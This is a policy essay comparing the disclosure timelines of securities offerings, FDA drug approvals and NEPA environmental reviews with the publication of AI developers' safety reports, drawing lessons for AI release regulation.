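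## Securities offerings: no sale until the disclosure is in effect

Since 1933, companies offering shares to the American public have generally had to disclose their finances and risks before taking investors' money. A company going public normally publishes its disclosures weeks before it sells any shares. A large, established company can publish a short update and sell the same day, because investors already have its regular reports. California lets every frontier AI developer publish a safety report on the same day it releases the model, even if the developer has never published one before.

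### From filing to sale

The main document is the registration statement, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks. The company files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. The part written for investors is called the prospectus.

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement, or to sell them before the statement has taken effect. Until 1954, companies couldn't make offers before the effective date either. Since then they have been able to look for buyers between filing and that date, so investors can study an offering before they have to decide. In 2012 Congress let certain younger companies ask large institutional investors whether they were interested before filing.

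While the company waits for the disclosure to take effect, it uses a preliminary prospectus, which can give a price range instead of a price. In a first offering, brokers must send it to expected buyers at least 48 hours before confirming a sale.

Under Section 8 of the Securities Act, a registration statement takes effect by default on the 20th day after filing. The SEC can shorten the wait, and an amendment normally restarts the count. The SEC can refuse to let a statement take effect if it is plainly incomplete or inaccurate, and can suspend it later if it finds a material falsehood. But it can't block a sale merely because the shares are a bad investment.

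Few companies rely on the 20-day default. They normally put a notice on the cover, called a delaying amendment, that postpones the effective date until SEC staff have reviewed the filing (Ervine 2025, *Corp Fin’s Updated Shutdown Guidance*). The staff send comments and the company revises the document, sometimes over several rounds. Companies accept the longer wait partly because the default has traditionally required them to fix their price 20 days ahead. Under the default, they would also give up any further staff comments on whether their disclosure is adequate (Olshan, *Time To Use Rule 473(b) and Remove the Section 8(a) Delaying Amendment*).

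Buyers can enforce much of the Act themselves. If a company sells shares illegally before the registration statement takes effect, Section 12 lets the buyer return them for a refund with interest. If the statement contained a material falsehood or omission when it took effect, Section 11 lets buyers sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. The company is generally liable even if the mistake was honest, but the directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

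Under Section 11, courts judge a registration statement as of its effective date, so a company has a strong reason to get it right the first time. California's AI law gives developers less reason to do so with their safety reports, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties.

### Anthropic's first offering

Anthropic followed these steps when it sold shares to the public in 2026. On June 1, it submitted a confidential draft to the SEC (Anthropic, 2026). On October 26, it filed a public registration statement and noted that it could not yet sell shares or accept offers to buy them. On November 10, it began its roadshow, a round of meetings where a company presents itself to investors, with an expected price of $70 to $78 a share.

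The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share that day and expected trading to begin on November 19. Anthropic said the sale closed on November 20 and that buyers paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares.

SEC staff had a draft for 147 days before the public saw the filing. The roadshow began 15 days after the public filing, the minimum wait for a company that has used confidential review. Investors had 23 days to read the filing before the first sale, whereas users of Claude Fable 5 got the model and its safety report on the same day.

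Confidential review is a concession to companies. Before it existed, they had to file their first draft and every amendment publicly, according to Goodwin's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025). Congress created it for younger companies in 2012. National Law Review's *SEC Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements* reports that the SEC opened it to all first offerings in 2017 and expanded it again in March 2025. Companies already public can now use it no matter how long ago they first sold shares.

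A company can now abandon an offering without showing its accounts to competitors. The public gets less time to read the disclosure, but the version it sees has usually been through several rounds of correction.

AI developers could follow the same order by giving a regulator a private draft first and publishing the report 15 days before launch. The model's safeguards may still be changing then, but securities law deals with a similar problem by letting a company publish a nearly complete document and fill in certain details at the end. Anthropic raised the price and the number of shares after its roadshow began. A developer could likewise publish its test results two weeks before release and add the final safeguard settings on release day, as long as it repeated any tests that the new settings affected.

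### The 20-day default during the 2025 shutdown

The federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, and SEC staff stopped reviewing registration statements. Companies could still go ahead with an offering by removing the delaying amendment from their registration statement and waiting 20 days for the statement to take effect. On October 9, the staff made this easier by letting companies leave the price out of the statement during the wait.

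To count the companies that took this route, Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025), in *Taking the Plunge*, searched the two main types of full registration statement filed between October 1 and November 6 for the exact notice that starts the 20-day count. They found 132. They could find only 23 from the 34-day shutdown of 2018–19, and to their knowledge none of those 23 took effect.

Thirty of the 132 were traditional first offerings, and another 20 were first offerings by shell companies raising money to buy a business. About 73 percent of the filings were amendments to earlier ones, which suggests that many of the companies had already received staff comments. The traditional first offerings were mostly small. Larger companies may have preferred to wait for the SEC, since it could still raise objections or suspend a statement after the 20 days.

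The shutdown shows that a public waiting period can operate without a regulator reading every document. Companies' liability for what they file helps make this tolerable. Gibson Dunn's *Post-Shutdown Guidance for Registration Statements* reports that when the government reopened, SEC staff reminded companies that they were still responsible for misstatements in filings that had taken effect automatically.

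A similar default would suit AI regulators with small budgets. A developer could launch once its report had been public for a fixed number of days, unless officials objected. The regulator could then concentrate on the riskiest models without holding up the others. But the default is dangerous if the regulator misses a model it should have stopped.

### The fast route for established issuers

A 20-day wait is costly for a company that sells shares or bonds often, because prices can change a lot in that time. The SEC addressed this with shelf registration, which it made a permanent rule in 1983. A company registers securities once and sells them in portions over the next three years. Before each sale, it files only a short supplement with the terms and any important news.

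In 2005, the SEC went further for what it calls well-known seasoned issuers. These companies generally have at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors or have issued $1 billion of registered debt. The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Operations During Federal Government Shutdown* explains that their shelf registrations take effect on filing, so even a government shutdown doesn't delay them.

Suppose such a company publishes its annual report in February 2026 and files a shelf registration that takes effect the same day, March 2. On the morning of September 14, it decides to raise money. It announces the sale that afternoon, files a preliminary supplement, takes orders from investors and sets the price in the evening. It files the final supplement by September 16. It can reuse the shelf until March 2029.

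| | Anthropic's first offering | The established issuer |
|---|---|---|
| SEC review before the first sale | At least 170 days from first draft | None required |
| New disclosure public before the sale | 23 days | A few hours |
| Earlier public reports investors can use | No regular SEC reports | Years of annual and quarterly reports |

The established issuer can move this quickly because its shelf registration refers investors to its annual and quarterly reports, and each new report automatically becomes part of the registration. To keep selling this quickly, the company must file those reports on time and report certain major events within days. If it is late, it can lose access to the short registration form for a year, sometimes over a single report, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026).

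### The SEC's 2026 proposals

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed opening the fast route to many more companies. At present, a company generally needs 12 months of public reporting and $75 million of shares held by outside investors to make full use of shelf registration. The proposal would drop both conditions, so a company could file a shelf registration immediately after its first offering. After a year of timely reports, any company listed on a national exchange, whatever its size, could generally file registrations that take effect automatically. The SEC estimates that the number of companies eligible for short-form registration could grow by more than 60 percent, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles.

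The proposal would also forgive one late report in 12 months if the company filed it within seven days of the deadline. It would reverse the default for ordinary registration statements, which would not take effect until the SEC acted unless the company expressly chose to have them take effect automatically after 20 days. This would match what most companies already do. The changes were still proposals in late October.

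Earlier in May, the SEC had proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If it adopts both changes, more companies will be able to sell securities at short notice while investors rely on older accounts. Companies would still have to disclose important changes before a sale, but investors would have fewer regular figures to check those disclosures against.

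### Whether investors value disclosure

*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) examines what happened when Congress extended regular reporting rules in 1964 to large companies whose shares traded outside the major exchanges. Companies on those exchanges had been subject to the rules since 1934. The extension made it possible to compare the newly covered companies with ones whose obligations had not changed.

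Shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than those of unaffected listed companies between the law's first proposal and the date it took effect, after adjustment for standard risk factors. In a separate test, shares in the most affected companies gained about 3.5 percent in the weeks around the companies' announcements that they had begun to comply.

Investors evidently thought the rules were worth having. But some of the gain may have come at the expense of company insiders, and the study does not show how much. It tested whether disclosure benefits investors, not when a company should disclose, so its results would be consistent with a report on the day of a sale or three weeks before it. Share prices reflect only what disclosure is worth to investors, so they can't measure any benefit to other people.

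### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea for AI is a standing report with a short update for each release. A developer could keep a public document that describes its testing methods, safeguards and the latest results for its current models, then publish a few pages on what changed in each new version. This would suit model series that are updated often, like Google's Flash models, and Meta already did something similar for Muse Spark's Contemplating mode.

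A short update is enough only if the new product resembles the old one. A large company's business usually changes little between quarterly reports, but a new AI model can differ sharply from the previous one. A short update would have been reasonable for Grok 4.6, but Grok 4.7 had a new base model and would have needed a full report, much as a first securities offering needs full disclosure.

AI regulators could also let developers earn faster treatment. A developer with a year of timely reports could publish its report on release day, while a newcomer would have to publish 15 days before release. A developer that missed a deadline would lose the faster treatment for a year, which would probably deter a company that releases a flagship model every few weeks more than California's maximum fine would. The 15-day wait would be hard on small developers, though, so it should apply only to models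 capable enough to justify it.

The comparison with securities is weaker when it comes to who gets hurt. If shares turn out to be worthless, the buyers bear most of the loss, and a clear warning lets them refuse to buy. But if attackers use an AI model to hack a hospital, the hospital may never have used the model or had any say in its release, so warning the model's customers does little to protect the hospital.

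Investors who read a prospectus also give some protection to those who don't. If professional investors find a problem, they pay less for the shares, and everyone who buys later benefits from the lower price. An AI model's price doesn't fall in the same way when an expert finds a dangerous capability in its safety report, and that capability may make the model more attractive to someone planning an attack.

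Liability would be harder to apply too. A shareholder can measure a loss by the fall in the share price, but the victim of a cyberattack would struggle to show that a false sentence in a safety report caused the harm. Honest disclosure also does not prevent a harmful release. The SEC lets a company sell risky shares if it describes the risks accurately, whereas drug regulators also judge the product.

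People who never chose to use a model may benefit more from the waiting period than from the report's effect on buyers. Fifteen days would be enough for a hospital to install overdue security updates, but only if the report described which kinds of attack to expect.

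## Drug approval: the regulator sees the evidence first, the public later

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to describe it honestly, as a company selling shares does, and also convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. The FDA studies the trial data for months before the first sale. The public gets the FDA's reasoning in the days and weeks after approval, and some of the trial data much later. Patients can reasonably accept this order because an independent regulator has already judged the evidence and could have refused the drug. The safety reports for Grok 4 and Muse Spark also came late, but no regulator had already judged the evidence for those models.

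### From application to decision

Under the U.S. Code, nobody may sell a new drug until the FDA's approval takes effect. The application must include the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods, the proposed label and full reports of the company's studies of safety and effectiveness.

The same law gives the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but the two sides can agree to take longer. In practice, the FDA works toward goals that it negotiates with the industry every five years. They are part of a program, created in 1992, in which drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the agency to meet these goals.

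According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, the agency first takes up to 60 days to check that an application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within 6 months for a priority application and 10 months for a standard one. The company therefore waits about 8 or 12 months after applying. The FDA tries to meet each goal at least 90 percent of the time. Among applications from the 2024 fiscal year, it decided 38 of 40 priority cases and 27 of 29 standard ones on time.

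The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fee program to 9.9 months in the decade from 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

The FDA can decide on time without approving the drug. In preliminary figures for the 2024 applications, it approved 76 percent of priority drugs and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round of review. If the agency misses its goal, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. A securities filing under the 20-day default, by contrast, takes effect unless officials intervene.

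### What the public gets, and when

The approved label gives doctors the drug's uses, dosage and known risks. It is ready by the time the drug is first sold, so the people using the drug get the most practical information on time. The later documents are mainly for researchers and others who want to check the FDA's decision. The table gives the deadlines for a drug with a new active ingredient.

| Document | Deadline |
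|---|---|
| Approved label | First sale |
| FDA's summary review | 48 hours after approval, unless it needs redaction |
| FDA's full set of review documents | 30 days after approval |
| Results of trials completed before approval | Company submits them within 30 days of approval; the government posts them within another 30 days |

The summary review must record any critical issues, the reviewers' disagreements with the company and with each other, and how they resolved them. Managers may not alter a scientific review once the reviewer has finished it. AI developers write their own system cards, so readers learn about a disagreement inside the company only if the company chooses to mention it.

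Trial results go into ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health. The U.S. Code normally requires a company to submit them within a year of finishing a trial. A company seeking its first approval for a drug can wait until 30 days after approval. For a new use of a drug already on sale, it can wait for the FDA's decision, but for no more than two years after it files notice of the delay. The library's guidance describes the same two-year limit for first approvals under the current regulation. Without such a limit, a company could keep unfavorable results private for as long as its application was pending.

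The penalty for late results grows with the delay. Troutman Pepper (2022), a law firm, reports that a company can owe up to $10,000 a day, starting 30 days after the FDA notifies it of the violation. After 100 days at that rate, the fine would reach $1 million, the most that California can charge for one violation of its AI law. A daily fine gives a company that is already late a reason to publish soon.

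Even after all these deadlines have passed, the public has seen less of the evidence than the FDA. The agency releases the remaining safety and effectiveness data on request only in certain circumstances, such as when it could approve the first generic copy. That can be many years after the drug went on sale, and until then outsiders must rely partly on the FDA's assessment of the data.

### Accelerated approval: selling before the final evidence

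For some serious diseases, the FDA lets a company sell a drug before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The U.S. Code section *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* allows approval if the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, before researchers know whether it extends lives. The FDA can require the company to run a confirmatory trial while patients are taking the drug.

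Of 100 confirmatory trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021, 54 were late, according to a study described by HCPLive, a medical news site. Companies had finished 27 of the late trials, typically about a year after the deadline, and had withdrawn 3. The other 24 were still incomplete. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, quotes the researchers as saying that accelerated approval "depends on timely follow-up trials".

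*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, found fewer overdue trials by a different measure. It examined all 278 accelerated approvals by the FDA's main drug center from 1992 through 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials that were between 5 and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials, though some of those drugs may work well.

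A generous deadline can be as much of a problem as a missed one. In 2021, the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, against the recommendation of its outside advisers. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* reports that its maker, Biogen, had nine years to complete the confirmatory trial. Patients could have taken a drug of uncertain benefit for most of a decade without Biogen missing the deadline. According to AJMC (2025), a managed care journal, Medicare offered only limited coverage, and Biogen withdrew the drug in January 2024.

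Aduhelm also shows that a regulator can have the full file and still make a questionable decision. HHS OIG later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite objections from its reviewers, its advisory committees or both. Two of the three drugs are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is delayed. Publishing the reviewers' disagreements lets outsiders look for such cases, although patients may already be taking the drug by then.

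In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory trials. The agency must now set the conditions for any such trial it requires by the day it approves the drug, and it can insist that the trial already be underway. It can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently or the trial fails. The company must also report its progress every 180 days, and the law requires the FDA to publish that information promptly. Patients and doctors can therefore see that a trial is falling behind before it misses its deadline.

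Safety problems can also emerge after approval. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, earlier research found that the FDA took safety action more often on drugs it had approved through its faster routes, including accelerated approval, than on those it had approved in the standard way. These actions include new warnings as well as withdrawals, so they do not always mean the approval was a mistake.

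### Whether deadlines make reviewers less careful

A regulator that must decide by a fixed date may approve a product it would otherwise have examined for longer. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). They compared drugs the FDA had approved in the two months before its deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, looking for safety problems that appeared after the drugs went on sale.

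In the results as first published, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before the deadline (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and the odds of a later boxed warning, the most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The withdrawal estimate was very imprecise because withdrawals are rare.

The FDA disputed the study's data and said its own analysis did not support the finding. The journal published the exchange and a correction, and Carpenter and his colleagues maintained their conclusion. The original ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect.

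The study found the problems concentrated among drugs approved just before the deadline, which fits better with hurried decisions than with difficult drugs taking longer to review and so piling up near the deadline. If difficulty were the cause, drugs approved after the deadline should have been at least as troublesome, since they took even longer to review.

Later research found a similar pattern around dates that have no legal force. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more reported harms, including hospitalizations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the most rushed approvals. Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing" and attribute the additional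 harms to laxer review. Neither study assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so other differences between the drugs could explain some of the results. Together, though, the studies make it plausible that a target date can weaken review, whether or not it is set by law.

Removing deadlines would also do harm, because patients would wait longer for drugs that work. A limited extension may be a better remedy. The FDA's proposed commitments for 2028 through 2032, published in August 2026, would keep the 6- and 10-month goals, according to the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the agency could extend a deadline once, by three months, while a company responded to problems found in a factory inspection. The FDA would also hire an outside group to study its first-round reviews. Congress must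 renew the fee program before it expires in September 2027.

This evidence applies more directly to government reviews of AI models than to California's deadline for public reports. The White House's voluntary framework lets officials delay a model for at most 30 days, so they could face the same pressure as drug reviewers. California's deadline moves with the launch, so a developer that needs another week of testing can release the model a week later, though competition may make that unattractive. In either system, running out of time is less dangerous if the product stays off the market until the checks are finished.

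### When a late public report is acceptable

An AI regulator could follow the FDA's timetable by reviewing all the evidence before release, publishing a summary of its decision within 48 hours and releasing the full documents within 30 days. Meta's full report on Muse Spark, which came after 20 days, would have met the 30-day deadline, while xAI's report on Grok 4 would have missed it by 12 days.

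But neither company qualified for that extra time by the FDA's standard. Meta's outside testers examined only part of the evidence and could not stop the launch. Readers had to trust Meta's conclusion that the model was within "safe margins" until the company published the supporting tests. An independent reviewer with the full file, including the finding that the model was probably high risk without safeguards, could have confirmed or rejected that conclusion on April 8.

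Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would provide such a reviewer by requiring approval before advanced AI models are released. As under the drug rules, the regulator could also be required to publish its reasons, including any disagreements among its staff. Fees from developers could help pay for the work, as fees from drug companies do for drug reviews.

Accelerated approval offers a template for tests that a developer can't finish before launch, such as a study of how people misuse a model in practice. A regulator could let the release go ahead if the developer had already started the study, agreed to a completion date and promised public progress reports. The regulator would also need the power to restrict the model if the developer fell behind. OpenAI promised further testing when it launched deep research, but no outside body could have enforced that promise.

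The pace of AI releases is the biggest obstacle to copying the drug system. Grok 4.5 was its company's newest model for 35 days. A 10-month review would have outlasted it and several successors, and the evidence would have described a product few people still wanted. Reviews of AI models would have to take weeks, which would give reviewers less time to notice mistakes.

Publishing early is also more useful for AI models than for drugs. Outside researchers can't rerun a large clinical trial when they read about it, but they can start testing a publicly available model within hours. A late safety report delays checks they could have made immediately.

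AI models also change more often after release than drugs do, though approved drugs change too. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA received 157 original applications and 3,454 requests to change how companies make approved drugs. It aims to review changes that need prior approval within four months and those that don't within six. An AI regulator could likewise require review before a developer retrains a model or loosens its safeguards, but let the developer fix a faulty filter at once and report the change afterwards.

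The FDA's process for adding a new warning to a drug's label would be too slow for AI. The drug's maker has 30 days to respond to the agency, and discussions can last another 30. The FDA can then take 15 days to issue an order, and the company 15 more to comply. That adds up to 90 days, unless the FDA speeds up the process to protect public health or extends the discussions. By contrast, Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards and revised its system card within two days of launch.

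## Environmental review: disclosure before the decision is made

The FDA studies a drug company's evidence largely in private and explains its decision afterwards, while American environmental law brings the public in earlier. A federal agency considering a project that could seriously affect the environment, such as a railway or a ski resort in a national forest, must publish a report on the likely effects before it decides. It can still approve the project if the report predicts serious harm. The procedure gives outsiders a chance to influence the decision, but a full review typically takes more than two years, and some AI developers replace their flagship models within weeks.

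### From notice to decision

The U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970), known as NEPA, requires agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" on major federal actions that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must describe the foreseeable effects, reasonable alternatives (including doing nothing) and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The statement has to accompany the proposal through the agency's review, so officials have it before they decide.

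The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, lists four milestones: a notice that the agency intends to prepare an environmental impact statement, a draft, a final statement and a record of the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) gives one project's dates, for an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, published a draft in October 2020, held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. It published the final statement, more than 3,600 pages long, in August 2021 and approved the railway that December.

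Agencies complete about 99 percent of reviews without a full environmental impact statement, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). If an agency expects no significant effects, or doesn't know whether there will be any, it can write a shorter environmental assessment. It can skip both documents for categorical exclusions, the kinds of action it has already classified as normally harmless.

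The table gives the main timing rules for a full statement. The statutory ones are in Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

| Stage | Rule | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent | Must invite public comment | Statute |
| Draft statement | At least 45 days for public comment | Council's regulations, now rescinded |
| Final statement | Due within two years; at most 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project | Statute, since 2023 |
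| Decision | At least 30 days after the final statement | Council's regulations, now rescinded |

In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had no authority to issue binding regulations. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the council in January 2025 to rescind its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect on April 11 of that year, and the council confirmed the removal in a final rule in January 2026.

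Agencies now work mainly from their own NEPA procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) offers a template for these procedures and guidance that agencies are free to ignore, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) explains. The public's chance to comment on a draft, and the pause before the decision, therefore depend largely on the agency in charge.

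### A process without a required outcome

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service compared five levels of development and chose the second largest, with room for 8,200 skiers. Its environmental impact statement warned that development nearby could pollute the valley's air and reduce the mule deer's winter range. A lower court ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for limiting this damage before it could issue a permit.

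The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that NEPA forbids "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose the entire deer herd, as long as it had first properly examined and disclosed that effect.

The Court still thought the order of events was important, because an early statement keeps an agency from discovering a problem only after "resources have been committed or the die otherwise cast". A published draft also lets other people respond, and the council's regulations at the time required the agency to discuss serious opposing views in the final statement. In the Methow Valley, local governments had the most to gain from early notice, because only they could control the building that would cause most of the harm.

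The same reasoning supports publishing an AI safety report before launch, because hospitals and software maintainers could then prepare for a model they can't stop. A rule like the old regulations would also have required OpenAI to answer The Midas Project's objection to GPT-5.3-Codex in writing before the launch. OpenAI could still have rejected the objection and released the model unchanged after the 30-day wait.

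### Reports written after a commitment

An agency that has already promised to take an action has a reason to find that action harmless. The clearest case involves the Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales. In 1995 the Makah asked federal officials to help them resume hunting after a break of about seventy years. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) agreed in writing to seek a quota for them from the International Whaling Commission.

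NOAA had not yet assessed the environmental effects. After a lawyer for the plan's opponents complained, it promised an assessment in July 1997 and published a draft 28 days later. In October it signed a second agreement with the Makah, and four days later it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact.

In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled by two votes to one that the assessment had come too late. The majority thought it "highly likely" that NOAA's promise had slanted the assessment in favor of whaling, and noted that NOAA had warned in it of a "difficult controversy" with the tribe if the government seemed to withdraw its support. The court ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and prepare a new assessment. If anyone challenged the new assessment, the government would have to prove that it was objective.

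Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented. He agreed that an assessment must come before an irreversible commitment, but thought none had been made, because the Makah still needed the commission's approval and federal regulations before they could hunt. He also objected that the majority had found nothing wrong with the assessment. He argued that agencies always have preferences, and that if courts treat a written preference as evidence of bias, officials will stop writing them down. He wanted judges to read the assessment and look for distortions.

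Kleinfeld was right that the majority inferred the bias from the sequence of events. But a report can be slanted without containing a false statement, because its author can influence the conclusion by choosing which uncertainties to stress or which comparison to make. The same court later held that the hunt required a full impact statement, so the finding of no significant impact was at least open to doubt.

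AI developers can face the same pressure. By the time staff write up a model's test results, the company may have set a launch date and promised customers access, and everyone involved knows which conclusion would disrupt those plans. OpenAI may have sincerely believed the lenient reading of its own framework that it applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, but that reading would have been more convincing if the company had published it before testing a model that needed it.

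The reporting lag does not show whether a company finished its analysis before deciding to launch. A company can decide first, write a report that supports the decision and still publish it on release day, while another can finish its analysis before deciding but publish it three weeks after release. To tell the difference, readers would need to know when the company completed its main tests, wrote its conclusions and committed to the release.

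The majority in the Makah case did not expect officials to be neutral and accepted that an agency can name a preferred option before finishing its review. It suggested that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the result of an environmental assessment. A developer can make a similar conditional promise, as Meta did in September 2026 when it announced a stronger reasoning mode for Muse Spark 1.3 but made the release depend on further safety testing.

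The Ninth Circuit based its timing rule partly on the council's regulations. The statute still requires a full impact statement to accompany the proposal through review, but it doesn't explicitly require the same of a shorter assessment like NOAA's.

### Deference to agencies

A lower court struck down both the impact statement and the approval for the Uinta Basin Railway because it wanted more analysis of the extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, though three of the eight justices joined a separate opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

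Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" about what to study and in how much detail. The Board did not have to examine the effects of separate drilling and refining projects it had no power to regulate. A flawed statement would not necessarily invalidate an approval, unless there was reason to think the agency might have refused the project after more analysis.

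Opponents now have less chance of using gaps in the report to overturn a project. Thomas (2025), in *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court’s NEPA Course Correction*, found that lower courts were following the ruling seven months later. The ruling was also consistent with the Court's record. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, counts eighteen NEPA cases in the Supreme Court, all of which the environmental side lost.

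The ruling was about how thorough a statement must be, so it does not directly settle what happens when one comes too late. But a government lawyer could use the ruling's last point to defend a late assessment, arguing that an earlier one would have led to the same decision.

The case for deference is weaker for AI companies. Kavanaugh relied on the agency's expertise and the discretion Congress had given it. A developer has the expertise, but nobody has given it the authority to weigh risks to the public against its own revenue. If a law required draft safety reports, officials would have more reason to question a developer's choices about what to test than judges have to question the Surface Transportation Board's choices about what to study.

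### How long the reviews take

The council's 2025 report covers 1,903 final impact statements from 2010 through 2024. The median time from notice to final statement fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. The share completed within two years rose from 24 to 41 percent.

A few very slow reviews raise the average. From 2010 to 2018, the median time from notice to decision was 3.5 years, but the mean was 4.5. Fifteen of the statements in the full set took between 13 and 14 years. Shorter assessments are much quicker, and those that the Department of Transportation began and completed from 2021 to 2023 took 9.6 months on average.

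Congress responded in 2023 with the two-year deadline and the page limits. Assessments got a one-year deadline and a 75-page limit. The deadlines are fairly flexible, because an agency can extend them after consulting the applicant. If the agency misses one, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new date, normally within 90 days. The project is not approved automatically if the agency misses a deadline. The page limits exclude appendices, so an agency can still produce thousands of pages.

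It is too early to credit these limits with the improvement. The median had already dropped to 2.5 years by 2021, and the council noted in January 2025 that the deadline was less than two years old.

People disagree about how much the reviews slow construction. Kavanaugh blamed NEPA for "delay upon delay" and for making railways, power lines and housing more expensive. He thought strict courts had made both problems worse, because agencies afraid of lawsuits wrote ever longer statements. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, concludes from its own review and earlier studies that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

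The lawsuit over the Uinta Basin Railway took far longer than the comment process. The Board went from the draft to the approval in 14 months. The Supreme Court ruled 41 months later, and construction had still not begun.

The mandatory waiting periods, 45 days for comments and 30 days before a decision, were also a small part of the total. Agencies usually took longer than the required 30 days, with a median of 2.8 months between the final statement and the decision. Most of the time went into preparing the statement, including periods when work had stopped.

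### What AI developers could borrow

An AI developer often finishes its tests in weeks, so it could adopt the comment period without the two-year study. It would publish a draft safety report, accept comments for a fixed time, and then publish a final version with its answers and its decision. This would be worthwhile only if the developer were willing to change its plans.

Environmental review's requirement to compare alternatives would be useful too. In a draft report, a company could describe the effects it expected from releasing the model to everyone, offering it only to selected partners, or waiting for better safeguards. Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners. In most safety reports, the company defends the release it has already chosen, so readers have little to compare it with.

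Categorical exclusions offer a better way to handle minor models than OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.1. An agency defines its exclusions before a project is proposed, whereas OpenAI explained why GPT-4.1 needed no system card only after people had asked for one. A developer could publish a list of exempt types of update in advance, and critics could dispute the categories without delaying a launch.

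### Where the comparison breaks down

NEPA governs public agencies, which usually decide once about a project that will last for decades. Private AI companies make release decisions repeatedly, and developers argue that releasing quickly has benefits. Even the 75-day minimum wait would be hard to fit between releases. SpaceXAI launched both Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 within 75 days of Grok 4.5.

A draft safety report would also alert competitors to a launch, a problem federal agencies don't face because they have no rivals trying to build the same railway first. If opponents could sue over gaps in a draft, as they can under NEPA, competitors could use the courts to delay a launch, and developers, like agencies, would have an incentive to write enormous reports.

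A company can also withdraw many AI models more easily than an agency can remove a railway. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours when the government intervened in June 2026. Withdrawing a model does not reverse the harm it has already done, but it limits further harm, which makes a long wait before launch harder to justify.

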